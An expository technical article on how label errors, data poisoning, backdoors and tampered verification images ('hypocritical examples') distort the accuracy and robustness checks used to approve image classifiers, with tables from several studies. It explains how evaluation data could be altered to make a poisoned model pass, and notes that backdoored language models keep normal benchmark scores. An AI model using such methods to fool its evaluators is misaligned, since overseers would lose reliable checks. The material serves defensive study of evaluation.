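Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors were systematic. In an example from Volkov and colleagues, a photograph of a sidewinder, a North American snake, is labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two species look almost identical to non-experts, so annotators who confuse them in the validation set will probably confuse them in the training set too.

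We can use Guo's figures to estimate roughly how much a network's score gains from repeating such errors. A ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the validation pictures, judged by the original labels. Of the pictures it misclassified, 28% had a wrong label, which is about 7% of the whole set. Since 11.1% of all labels were wrong, the network must have repeated the wrong label for the remaining 4% or so. Those answers were counted as correct, so they would account for about 4 points of its score of roughly 75%. Some of those labels may be right after all, since the relabellings often disagree.

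Wrong labels also make networks look worse on the same test set. Guo examined the pictures that all 66 networks in one group had apparently misclassified and found that 61% were mislabelled. A developer who reviews only a model's apparent failures will find and correct these errors, which raises the score. The developer will miss the wrong labels that the model repeats, because those answers are counted as correct.

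When Volkov and colleagues replaced the labels, the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet rose by at most 1.2%, even though the new scoring accepts any valid label. Multimodal language models, which process both text and pictures, gained 5 to 6%. This is probably because the ImageNet networks had learned the annotators' errors and lost credit for repeating them, while the language models had learned mostly from other data and had less of this credit to lose.

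Label errors could also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on 1,428 mislabelled ImageNet pictures for which most crowd workers agreed on a better label.

| Network | Agreed with the original label | Agreed with the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |

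On these pictures, NASNet-large ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning systematic labelling errors. The reversal is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A picture could enter the comparison only if a ResNet-50's predictions had cast doubt on its label, which probably favours similar networks. The predictions of another ResNet-50, with the same design as the one in the table but from a different software library, matched only 66.8% of the corrected labels. AlexNet, an old and comparatively inaccurate network, came last with the corrected labels.

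On the full ImageNet validation set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of models. According to Northcutt and colleagues, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of these mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9% to about 9%. A company's own data, which fewer people have checked, could well have a share that high.

Collecting new verification pictures by the same method doesn't solve the problem. Volkov and colleagues report that ImageNetV2, whose makers closely followed ImageNet's original procedure, has the same structural problems at a similar rate.

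### When the damage affects only rare inputs

Clean accuracy is an average, so errors on a small group of pictures barely change it. This happened when Fowl and colleagues poisoned the pictures of a few people. A developer can detect such errors by calculating accuracy separately for each group. Even 100 pictures of the affected people would be enough, because accuracy on those pictures fell by 78 points and the margin of error would be about 7 points.

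Measuring accuracy reveals damage only if the verification set contains the inputs on which the model fails. A backdoor stays hidden because ordinary verification pictures don't contain its trigger. Khan and Abusaqer tested this with the same datasets and classifiers as in their label-noise experiment. They added a small white square to some training pictures and labelled all of these as one target class. They then measured accuracy on clean test pictures, and how often the classifier chose the target class for test pictures of other classes that had the square. The table gives the results when 5% of the training pictures (400 of 8,000) contained the trigger.

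| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Triggered pictures assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 90.10% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 83.30% | 99.6% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 94.80% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 82.30% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 76.15% | 99.3% |
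| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 84.55% | 99.2% |

None of these changes in clean accuracy is larger than the margin of error. Khan and Abusaqer also tried backdoors in 10% and 20% of the training pictures. Clean accuracy fell by more than the margin only once, when the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST lost 3.3 points at 20%.

Giving 5% of the digits random wrong labels lowered logistic regression's clean accuracy by 2.4 points, while the backdoor didn't lower it, even though the backdoor pictures also have wrong labels. Random wrong labels conflict with the correct labels of similar pictures, so the classifier can't fit both without changing its predictions for ordinary digits. The backdoor labels always occur with the white square, so the classifier can fit them by giving a large weight to a few corner pixels. Those pixels are normally black in a picture of a digit, so its predictions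 for clean pictures stay almost the same.

These were simple classifiers with an obvious trigger and one training run per setting, so the exact figures don't apply to deep networks, but the weakness of the check is more general. Testing on many more clean pictures would measure clean accuracy more precisely but would reveal nothing about the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer could measure the backdoor because they had planted it themselves, whereas a developer normally doesn't know what to look for. The same pattern holds for language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a backdoor left performance on ordinary inputs and standard benchmarks close to that of an unpoisoned model.

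An attacker can also target particular inputs without a trigger. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, studied this in malware detectors, which classify programs as malicious or harmless. Their developers often take training labels from antivirus software. The attack added files that the software had mislabelled, in order to make a detector misclassify 60 chosen programs, half of them malicious and half harmless.

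The added files made up 0.06% of the training data for each target, or 3.7% for all 60 together. Eight detectors had classified all the targets correctly before the files were added. Afterwards, they misclassified 92% of them on average. With five added files per target, they misclassified 56%. These results assume that the developer collects the attacker's files, which an attacker can't guarantee.

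The attack hardly changed the detectors' performance on clean test files. Yang and colleagues measured this performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of malware detected. Averaged over five amounts of poison, the score was 97.43% without the attack and 97.37% with it. In their other experiments, with a single target or a different source of labels, the average fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

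A drop of this size is expected. The test set contained about 48,000 files, so a detector that got all 60 targets wrong would lose about 0.12 points of accuracy, which is less than the margin of error at this level (about 0.14 points).

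## Verification images altered to hide a model's mistakes

An honest clean-accuracy check rejects most ruined networks, but it depends on verification pictures that nobody has tampered with. A *hypocritical example* is a verification picture that the model classified wrongly until a change within the perturbation budget made it right. It is the reverse of an adversarial example. If $f$ is the classifier, $x$ a picture and $y$ its true label, then $f(x) \neq y$, and the altered picture $x'$ satisfies

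$$f(x') = y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

Tao and colleagues introduced the term in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, where they call the person who makes such changes a false friend. The altered picture still shows the same object and its label is correct, so someone looking through the set finds nothing wrong. The model also classifies the picture correctly. The harm comes after deployment, when the model has to classify pictures that nobody has altered to help it classify them correctly.

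### What an attacker needs

A supplier might alter verification images to sell a model that falls short of the contract, or a saboteur might do so to get a bad model into service. The saboteur could also have poisoned the training data beforehand. Verification would normally expose such poisoning, but Tao and colleagues point out that it may not if the attacker can also alter the verification images.

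An attacker can get altered pictures into verification data in two ways. One is to upload them to the internet, where developers may collect them. The other is to alter what the cameras will see during a test. Self-driving cars in Beijing must pass tests on designated routes, and someone disguised as a road cleaner could alter a stop sign there. Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues (2026) add in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* that clients of machine-learning services often supply their own test data, and that hundreds of projects reuse the same public datasets, split the same way into training and test pictures.

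To produce the results below, an attacker needs the trained model with all its parameters, the verification pictures with their true labels, and a chance to replace those pictures after training and before verification. An employee or supplier who handles the verification pictures could have all three. A stranger who uploads pictures to the internet has none of them, because the developer collects the pictures before the model exists.

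Someone with that much control could more simply relabel or delete the pictures the model gets wrong, but a reviewer could notice the false labels or missing files. Altering the pictures keeps the number of files, their labels and their appearance the same.

The attacker must also control enough of the verification set. Suppose the model always classifies altered pictures correctly, and the attacker supplies a randomly chosen share $q$ of the set. A model with clean accuracy $a$ then scores

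$$(1-q)\,a + q.$$

An attacker who alters a tenth of the verification images, without being able to choose which ones, can raise the measured accuracy of a network trained on random labels only from 9.8% to 18.8%. Reaching the required 90% would mean altering 89% of the images, compared with a third for a model whose clean accuracy is 85%. An attacker who can choose would alter only images the model misclassifies, which lowers these shares to 80% and 5%. Small-scale tampering is therefore a danger mainly for models that are already close to the requirement.

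### Accuracy on altered pictures

Tao and colleagues altered the verification pictures to hide the mistakes of each network whose clean accuracy they had measured, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures in percent. Most figures are averages of five training runs.

| Dataset and network | Untrained | Random pixels | Random labels | Poisoned | Clean |
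|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 57.3 | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 40.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 99.6 | 86.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 55.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 7.3 | 81.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
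| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4.5 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Every network trained on random labels, poisoned pictures or clean data scored above 99% on the altered verification images. On CIFAR-10, three of the ResNet-18s would have met the hypothetical requirement of 99.9%, although their accuracies on clean images were 9.8%, 11.1% and 94.4%. The ResNet-18 trained on random pixels fell 0.1 percentage points short.

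The results after training on random pixels are weaker and vary more. On CIFAR-100 the average was 81.9% with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so at least one of the five runs must have scored below 60%. On Tiny-ImageNet the standard deviation was 28 points. Tao and colleagues suggest that the difference between random pixels and photographs causes this. How easily a small change to a photograph can steer such a network may therefore depend largely on chance.

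Untrained networks varied even more, from 99.6% for the fully connected network to 4.5% for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, possibly because the random starting parameters are poorly scaled, so that small changes to the picture barely affect the output of some networks. The scores also depend on the method used to search for changes. In a separate comparison, an untrained ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 8.5% scored 28.3% on pictures altered in a single step, 82.6% after 20 steps and 88.2% with the most effective method. All such figures are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

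Tao and colleagues also tried a tighter limit of 0.5 on the length of the whole change. At 8/255 per value, a change to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture can have a length of 1.74. Under the tighter limit, WideResNet-28-10 still scored at least 99.99%, whether trained on random labels, poisoned pictures or clean data. But the fully connected network trained on clean data reached only 88.7%, and VGG-16 trained on random labels 89.7%. For some networks, then, changes this small can hide only some of the mistakes.

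A perfect score on CIFAR-10 should arouse suspicion, because some of the test labels are wrong. The altered pictures made the model match even those labels. But an attacker can leave some pictures unaltered to get whatever score seems believable.

### Why good training data don't prevent it

Bad training data determine how many mistakes a network makes, but hiding those mistakes depends on the network's sensitivity to small changes in the pictures, which networks trained on clean data have too. The ResNet-18 trained on clean data misclassified only 5.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, and small changes to those pictures corrected every mistake.

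*Amicable Aid* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in networks trained on ordinary data. It treated the changes as potentially helpful and did not study them as a way to deceive a tester. Three common networks correctly classified 68.9% to 78.8% of unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures and 71.6% to 76.2% of unaltered ImageNet pictures. Changing each colour value by at most 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps, raised all six scores to 100.0%. The networks also gave the correct class an average probability that rounded to 1.000, so a tester would not have seen low confidence as a warning sign.

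Kim and colleagues then allowed changes so large that people could no longer recognise the pictures. The networks still classified 77.6% to 91.5% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, so a correct answer on an altered picture is not evidence that the network has recognised the object in it.

The two-Gaussian model from the section on poisoned images, with its one strong and 40,000 weak features, shows the same separation in numbers. Suppose the attacker can move every feature of a clean verification example by 0.02. For the classifier learned from clean data, moving all features towards the correct class raises the average of $S$ from 5 to 13.02. For the classifier learned from shifted data, which gives the weak features negative weights, the attacker moves the weak features the other way. The average of $S'$ then rises from $-3$ to $5.02$, and accuracy becomes

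$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5.02}{\sqrt5}\right) = \Phi(2.245) = 98.8\%.$$

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on altered data | Share of mistakes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from clean data | 98.7% | Over 99.99% | Nearly all |
| Learned from shifted data | 9.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Strong feature only | 84.1% | 84.6% | 3.0% |

An attacker can hide the mistakes of the best and the worst classifier almost equally easily, because both rely on the weak features. The third classifier makes far more mistakes than the best one, but an attacker can hide very few of them.

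### Hypocritical risk

Tao and colleagues define the *hypocritical risk* of a classifier $f$ as the share of pictures for which some change within the budget produces the correct answer:

$$R_{\text{hyp}}(f, D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big(f(x') = y\big)\Big].$$

$D$ is the distribution of the images, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The quantity is the highest accuracy that a false friend could produce.

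Hypocritical risk also counts pictures that the model already classifies correctly, since a false friend is allowed to leave a picture unaltered. A very accurate model therefore has a high hypocritical risk even if none of its mistakes can be hidden. To measure what a false friend adds, we need the same quantity for misclassified pictures only. We call this share $h$ and the natural risk $r$.

The relation between them follows from counting. A share $1-r$ of the pictures is right from the start. Of the remaining share $r$, a fraction $h$ becomes right after a change. Adding the two gives

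$$R_{\text{hyp}} = (1-r) + rh = 1-(1-h)\,r,$$

and solving for $h$ gives

$$h = 1-\frac{1-R_{\text{hyp}}}{r}.$$

The ResNet-18 with adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 data had a clean accuracy of 84.08% and scored 96.92% on altered pictures. Its natural risk was 15.92%, and 3.08% of the altered pictures were still wrong, so

$$h = 1-\frac{0.0308}{0.1592} \approx 0.807.$$

The network misclassified 1,592 of 10,000 pictures. The alterations removed 1,284 of these mistakes (about 81%) from the score and left 308.

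Tao and colleagues compared altering misclassified images so that a network would classify them correctly with altering them so that it would choose some other specified class. For adversarially trained networks, the first succeeded far more often, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This is probably because the correct class is often the network's second choice when it misclassifies an image, so a small change is enough.

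### What adversarial risk leaves out

*Adversarial risk*, which is one minus robust accuracy, doesn't measure this weakness. It counts every misclassified picture as a failure, whether or not a change could correct the mistake, so it doesn't depend on $h$. Two of the Tiny-ImageNet networks had the same measured robust accuracy, 22.03%, but small changes hid about 47% of one network's mistakes and 52% of the other's.

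*Stability risk* covers both directions. It is the share of pictures for which some allowed change alters the model's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. If $a$ is now the share of correctly classified pictures that an allowed change can spoil, and $s$ is the share of misclassified pictures whose answer such a change can alter, then

$$R_{\text{sta}} = (1-r)\,a + rs, \qquad s \ge h.$$

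$s$ is at least as large as $h$ because a mistake can't become right unless the answer changes. It can be larger, since a change may also turn one wrong answer into another. The product $rh$ is the amount by which a false friend can raise the score, so

$$rh \ \le\ R_{\text{sta}} - (1-r)\,a \ \le\ R_{\text{sta}}.$$

If a model's stability risk were 5%, no alteration within the budget could raise its score by more than five points.

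For the adversarially trained network in the example, altering the pictures made right answers wrong for 32.1% of all pictures and wrong answers right for 12.8%. These are different pictures, so the network's stability risk is at least 44.9%. Its measured accuracy could be anywhere from 52.0% to 96.9%, depending on who altered the pictures, although its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 84.1%. Such measurements don't give an upper bound on the stability risk, because a better search might find changes that flip more answers. The inequality gives a guarantee only if someone has proved such a bound.

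A model with a low hypocritical risk can still be inaccurate. Tao and colleagues show this with a line divided into alternating intervals of width $\varepsilon$. In one kind of interval every example is positive, and in the other only a quarter are. The most accurate classifier answers "positive" in the first kind and "negative" in the second. It is wrong one time in eight, but all its mistakes can be hidden, because each is a positive example within $\varepsilon$ of an interval where the classifier answers "positive". A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong three times in eight, and none of its mistakes can be hidden because its answer never changes. Making a network less sensitive may therefore reduce its accuracy.

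### Training remedies and their cost

Adversarial training doesn't aim at hypocritical risk, but it reduces sensitivity to small changes and so makes some mistakes harder to hide. Tao and colleagues compared it with two methods that add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\big].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, KL is a standard measure of the difference between two such lists, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In TRADES, an existing variant of adversarial training, $x'$ is the allowed change that alters the probabilities most, so the method counters stability risk. In the researchers' own method, THRM (Trade-off for Hypocritical Risk Minimization), $x'$ is the change that most favours the correct label, so the penalty discourages the network from changing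 its answer when an image is altered to help it.

They also tested a type of network that can be formally verified. Its units are built so that changing each colour value by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each class score by at most $\varepsilon$. So if a wrong class leads the correct one by at least $2\varepsilon$, no allowed change can put the correct class ahead. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 after training on clean data. All networks except the last are ResNet-18s.

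| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered pictures | Share of mistakes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 100.00% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training | 84.08% | 96.92% | 80.7% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 81.05% | 95.17% | 74.5% |
| TRADES, λ = 40 | 71.97% | 85.82% | 49.4% |
| TRADES, λ = 100 | 65.82% | 79.30% | 39.4% |
| THRM, λ = 20 | 86.15% | 97.47% | 81.7% |
| THRM, λ = 40 | 81.19% | 94.18% | 69.1% |
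| THRM, λ = 100 | 73.65% | 85.85% | 46.3% |
| Network with certified bounds | 56.66% | 77.06% | 47.1% |

THRM offers the better trade-off if hidden mistakes are the only concern. With λ = 100, it was more accurate than TRADES with λ = 40, and fewer of its mistakes could be hidden. But even at this setting, the strongest that Tao and colleagues tried, 46.3% of its mistakes could still be hidden, and clean accuracy fell by almost 21 points. THRM's advantage was larger on datasets with more classes. At λ = 100, small changes hid 30.5% of its mistakes on CIFAR-100 and 23.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell by 14 and 16 points. With TRADES, they hid 40.8% and 32.5%, and accuracy fell by 27 and 24 points.

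TRADES is the better choice if the model must also withstand adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it had a robust accuracy of 53.3% at a clean accuracy of about 81%, compared with 40.8% for THRM.

The proofs for the certified network guarantee that nobody can hide more than 62.8% of its mistakes within the budget. The remainder is about 37%, though Tao and colleagues describe it as nearly half. The guarantee is still useful, because the network can't score more than 83.9% on any version of these pictures altered within the budget. It would fail a 90% accuracy requirement even if every picture had been altered. However, its clean accuracy of 56.7% is close to that of the simple fully connected network.

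Judging the remedies by the share of mistakes hidden makes them look more effective than they are. The standard network made 562 mistakes in 10,000 pictures, and hiding all of them raised its score by 5.6 points. THRM with λ = 100 made 2,635 mistakes, and hiding 1,220 of them raised its score by 12.2 points, so a deceived tester would overestimate its accuracy by more than twice as much. THRM does keep the altered score below 86%, so the network would fail a requirement of 90%, but the standard network meets that requirement with its true accuracy of 94.4%.

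The remedies are easier to justify when the training pictures are poisoned, because some of the remedies then also repair the model. With standard training, the poisoned ResNet-18 scored 11.1% on clean pictures and 100% on altered ones. With adversarial training it scored 82.7% and 96.2%, so the altered pictures overstated its accuracy by much less. THRM gave no such protection at low values of λ. At λ = 5, the model scored 15.4% on clean pictures and 99.95% on altered ones. Clean accuracy recovered only at λ = 20, where it reached 84.5%.

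Tao and colleagues did not test the remedies on random pixels or random labels. Adversarial training has difficulty fitting such data, and ordinary data cleaning can remove it. Whoever trains the model also decides whether to use the remedies, so a buyer gains nothing from them if a dishonest supplier leaves them out.

### Attacks without full access

Tao and colleagues computed the alterations separately for each finished network, with full access to its parameters, to show the worst case. They did not test whether pictures altered to help one network would also help another, although their scenario of strangers uploading pictures depends on this being true.

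Ordinary adversarial perturbations often fool a second network too, so some transfer is likely. Changes that strengthen the evidence for an image's correct class might therefore help several reasonably good models. They are less likely to help a network trained on random labels, because its "cat" class has no connection to real cats. If so, an attacker without access to the model could make a mediocre one look better, but not a ruined one. None of these studies tested this directly.

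An attacker with even less control might want a single pattern that helps the network classify every picture correctly, for example as a film on a camera lens. Kim and colleagues found such patterns difficult to produce for ordinary networks. Every picture has to end up in its own class, whereas a universal adversarial pattern can push pictures into any wrong class. A change that helps the network recognise a car may also make it misclassify a frog. Training the networks on specially modified pictures made the helpful patterns easier to find.

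An altered road sign would also have to work from different distances and in different light, which the digital experiments didn't cover. Tao and colleagues mention other researchers who design physical objects that a model can recognise more reliably. That work is meant to help, but it suggests that physical objects, as well as image files, could be altered in a model's favour.

### Whether people would notice

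The claim that people would miss the changes is based on the small perturbation budget, since Tao and colleagues report no experiment with human inspectors. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) gives some indirect evidence from a different kind of tampering, in which a picture turns into another one when software shrinks it to the size a network needs. Most participants identified the pictures as the cause of the problem they had been given, but only 9% noticed the noise in them, and only two said that someone had tampered with them.

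Knowing about the attack did not help participants much. They still often mistook altered pictures for untouched ones, and untouched pictures for altered ones. They had little background in attacks on machine-learning systems, so a trained inspector might do better, but changes of up to 8/255 may be less visible than the noise in that experiment.

### Later tests and real cases

Tao and colleagues left open whether altered pictures could also make a model look more robust than it is. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that they can, in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-Faced Attacks*. The measured robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was 51.7% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 78.6% on hypocritical examples and 82.8% on pictures altered specifically to pass the robustness test. Replacing the clean-accuracy check with a robustness check on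 the same tampered files would therefore not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether their own kind of alteration transfers, and report inflated robustness in all their experiments. Two of them had worked on the original study, so *Amicable Aid* is the more independent confirmation of the basic effect.

Pajola and colleagues instead tried to make a developer choose the wrong model from a group of candidates. They replaced the images used to compare the models with generated ones that raised the loss of the models the attacker wanted to eliminate. This can be enough to change the ranking, so the attacker doesn't have to make a bad model look good. The method doesn't limit how far the new images can differ from the originals, so the results don't show what invisible changes could achieve.

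The experiment compared an attacker who knew all the candidate models completely with one who knew only which designs the developer was considering. On MNIST, both attackers led the developer to a model whose loss on untouched data was about 21 times that of the model the developer would otherwise have chosen. On CIFAR-10, the loss was only 12% higher with full knowledge and 18% higher without it. An attempt to make the developer choose a slower model worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where the attacker with full knowledge led the developer to a faster one.

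Replacing the whole set had no clear advantage over replacing part of it. A comparison between models may therefore be easier to corrupt than a check against a fixed minimum, at least on simple data.

All of these results come from laboratories, and the research literature doesn't appear to contain a real case in which someone used altered verification images to get a substandard model approved. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a model approved this way would look like an ordinary one that did well in testing and performed poorly in use.

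## Measuring robustness: what it adds and what it misses

A robustness check can reveal damage that leaves clean accuracy intact, such as the effect of memorised wrong labels. But the score depends heavily on how the developer trained the network, and it is too high whenever the tester fails to find the worst change to an image.

### Damage that leaves clean accuracy intact

Sanyal and colleagues describe an artificial task in which a damaged model and a sound one can have the same clean accuracy. Each input is a number within a quarter of some whole number, and its true class depends on the binary digits of that whole number. Some training labels are wrong. One learner uses rules based on the binary digits, which can't fit isolated wrong labels, so it picks the rule that fits most of the data, which is the true one. The other learner marks out intervals on the number line and can fit every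 wrong label by giving it a tiny interval of its own. With enough examples, both can classify new inputs perfectly. But if an attacker can shift the inputs by some fixed amount, however small, the second model misclassifies at least 10% of them. The first is unaffected by any shift smaller than a quarter.

In the digit experiments, networks that memorised random wrong labels lost robust accuracy much faster than clean accuracy. Ordinary annotation mistakes are harder to detect by measuring robustness, because the human errors that Paleka and Sanyal tested hardly reduced it on CIFAR-10. A good robustness score is therefore no evidence that annotators worked carefully.

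Poisoned images can also cause damage that only a robustness check reveals. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to strengthen the non-robust features of CIFAR-10, then adversarially trained five other types of network on the altered images. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on unmodified test images was 3 to 10 points higher, but accuracy under a 20-step attack was 12 to 14 points lower. The attacker did not need to know which type of network the developer would use.

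### Separating ordinary mistakes from overturned answers

Adversarial risk, which is one minus robust accuracy, combines the pictures that the model gets wrong anyway with the right answers that an attack can overturn. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao and colleagues separate the two:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = R_{\text{nat}} + (1-R_{\text{nat}})\,a.$$

Here $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural risk and $a$ is the share of right answers that some change within the budget can overturn.

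Their ResNet-18 with adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 data classified 8,408 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly. Under attack, 5,198 of those answers stayed right and 3,210 became wrong, so $a$ is 3,210/8,408, or 38.2%. The formula gives

$$0.1592 + 0.8408 \times 0.382 \approx 0.480.$$

The table splits the risk in the same way for other ResNet-18 networks, all tested at 8/255. The middle columns show percentages of all test pictures. The last two rows come from the study of strengthened features, which used a stronger attack, AutoAttack, so they are comparable only with each other.

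| Training | Data | Ordinary mistakes | Overturned answers | Adversarial risk | Share of right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 5.6 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100% |
| Standard | Poisoned | 88.9 | 11.1 | 100.0 | 100% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 15.9 | 32.1 | 48.0 | 38% |
| Adversarial | Poisoned | 17.4 | 31.3 | 48.7 | 38% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 17.8 | 35.2 | 53.0 | 43% |
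| Adversarial | Strengthened features | 11.9 | 52.6 | 64.6 | 60% |

In the last pair, the poison reduced ordinary mistakes by about 6 points but increased overturned answers by more than 17 points. A developer who looked only at the total would know that the network had become less robust, but not that it had also become more accurate.

### When the score says nothing about the data

The excellent network and the useless one in the first two rows of the table both have a robust accuracy of zero. This was typical of standard training. Across all the network types and datasets for which Tao and colleagues tabulate it, robust accuracy at 8/255 never exceeded 0.91%, whether the training data were clean, poisoned, mislabelled or pure noise. On the house-number pictures, an untrained network scored 0.85% under attack and a network with 96.6% clean accuracy scored 0.32%, but this difference is not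 meaningful.

A tester can learn more by using smaller budgets, or by searching for the smallest change to each image that flips the classifier's answer. The harm from random wrong labels in CIFAR-10 appeared at budgets of about one brightness step or less. The tester still needs a comparison, such as a similar network trained on labels known to be good, because ordinary networks are fragile for other reasons too.

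After adversarial training, the scores are no longer zero, but they may still be nearly equal. The network trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures scored 51.34% under attack, and the one trained on clean pictures scored 51.98%. With 10,000 test pictures, each score has a margin of error of about one point, so a tester couldn't tell from the scores which network was trained on poisoned data.

In the model, this flaw is better described as mostly repaired than as hidden. The poisoned network misclassified 1.4 percentage points more unaltered images than the clean one, but slightly fewer of its correct answers could be changed by altering the image. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, poisoning lowered robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

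The pictures are still poisoned. If the developer later switches to standard training to regain clean accuracy, the same pictures will ruin the network. The robustness score was accurate for the first model, but it would have been a poor reason to trust the dataset.

### Random noise finds very little

Testing a model by adding random noise to the verification pictures takes little compute, but it hardly ever finds the changes that an attacker would choose. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared random and chosen changes to the same pictures in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class tasks, such as airplanes against cats, and trained a separate convolutional network for each. For each picture, they used the gradient to look for a small change that made the network's answer wrong. When they found one, they also tried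 2,000 random changes to that picture, up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large.

The table gives their results for test pictures. The figures for the first three datasets are medians over several two-class tasks. Others had trained the ImageNet networks to distinguish all 1,000 classes. The last three columns show how many of the vulnerable pictures were exposed by at least one of the 2,000 random changes.

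| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Pictures that a chosen change overturns | Exposed, up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

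Random testing would have missed more than 99% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images, even with 2,000 attempts per image and changes twice as large as those that fool the classifier.

An attacker can cross the boundary between two classes with a much smaller change than a random one would usually need, because the attacker moves the picture straight towards the boundary. A random change spreads its length over all 3,072 colour values, so hardly any of it goes in that direction. Sutton and colleagues prove that, if the boundary is flat near the picture, the probability of crossing it by chance shrinks exponentially as the number of values grows. For random changes up to ten times as long as the shortest one that crosses the boundary, that probability is about 37% with ten values but only about one in 70 million with 3,072.

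At that rate, 2,000 random attempts would almost never succeed, yet they exposed 40% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures. Real boundaries may curve towards the picture, or the attack may have missed the shortest dangerous change, in which case the true ratio is larger than ten. Treating the boundary as a flat wall explains why random testing is weak, but not how weak it is for a particular network. Random testing can also work well if most pictures lie extremely close to a boundary, but such a classifier would be easy to fool.

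The two kinds of test measure different quantities. Testing with random corruption estimates the average accuracy over changes $\delta$ drawn from some distribution $Q$, and robust accuracy takes the worst change for each picture:

$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[\mathbf{1}(f(x+\delta)=y)\big],$$

$$\text{worst case} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}(f(x+\delta)=y)\Big].$$

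If all the random changes stay within the budget, average accuracy can't be lower than worst-case accuracy. The average is the right measure for a camera that sometimes produces static, as in Dai and Berleant's tests with mixtures of noise and rotation, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do. Random noise also didn't work as a substitute for adversarial training. When Sutton and colleagues added large random changes to the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the networks remained about as vulnerable to attack and lost a lot of accuracy.

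### Weak attacks and useless gradients

A deliberate attack is a much better test, but it gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that testers must rely on such estimates because checking every allowed change exactly is computationally intractable in general. Stronger attacks bring the estimate closer to the true value but usually take more computation.

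Tao and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attack can matter. The table gives accuracy under three attacks at 8/255 for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. "Poisoned" means pictures with strengthened non-robust features. AutoAugment alters the training pictures to add variety, and MART is a variant of adversarial training.

| Data and training | One step | 20 steps | AutoAttack |
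|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, budget 8/255 | 56.63% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| Poisoned, budget 8/255 | 47.93% | 37.61% | 35.44% |
| Poisoned, budget 8/255, AutoAugment | 48.87% | 40.19% | 35.07% |
| Poisoned, budget 14/255 | 56.86% | 52.92% | 48.63% |
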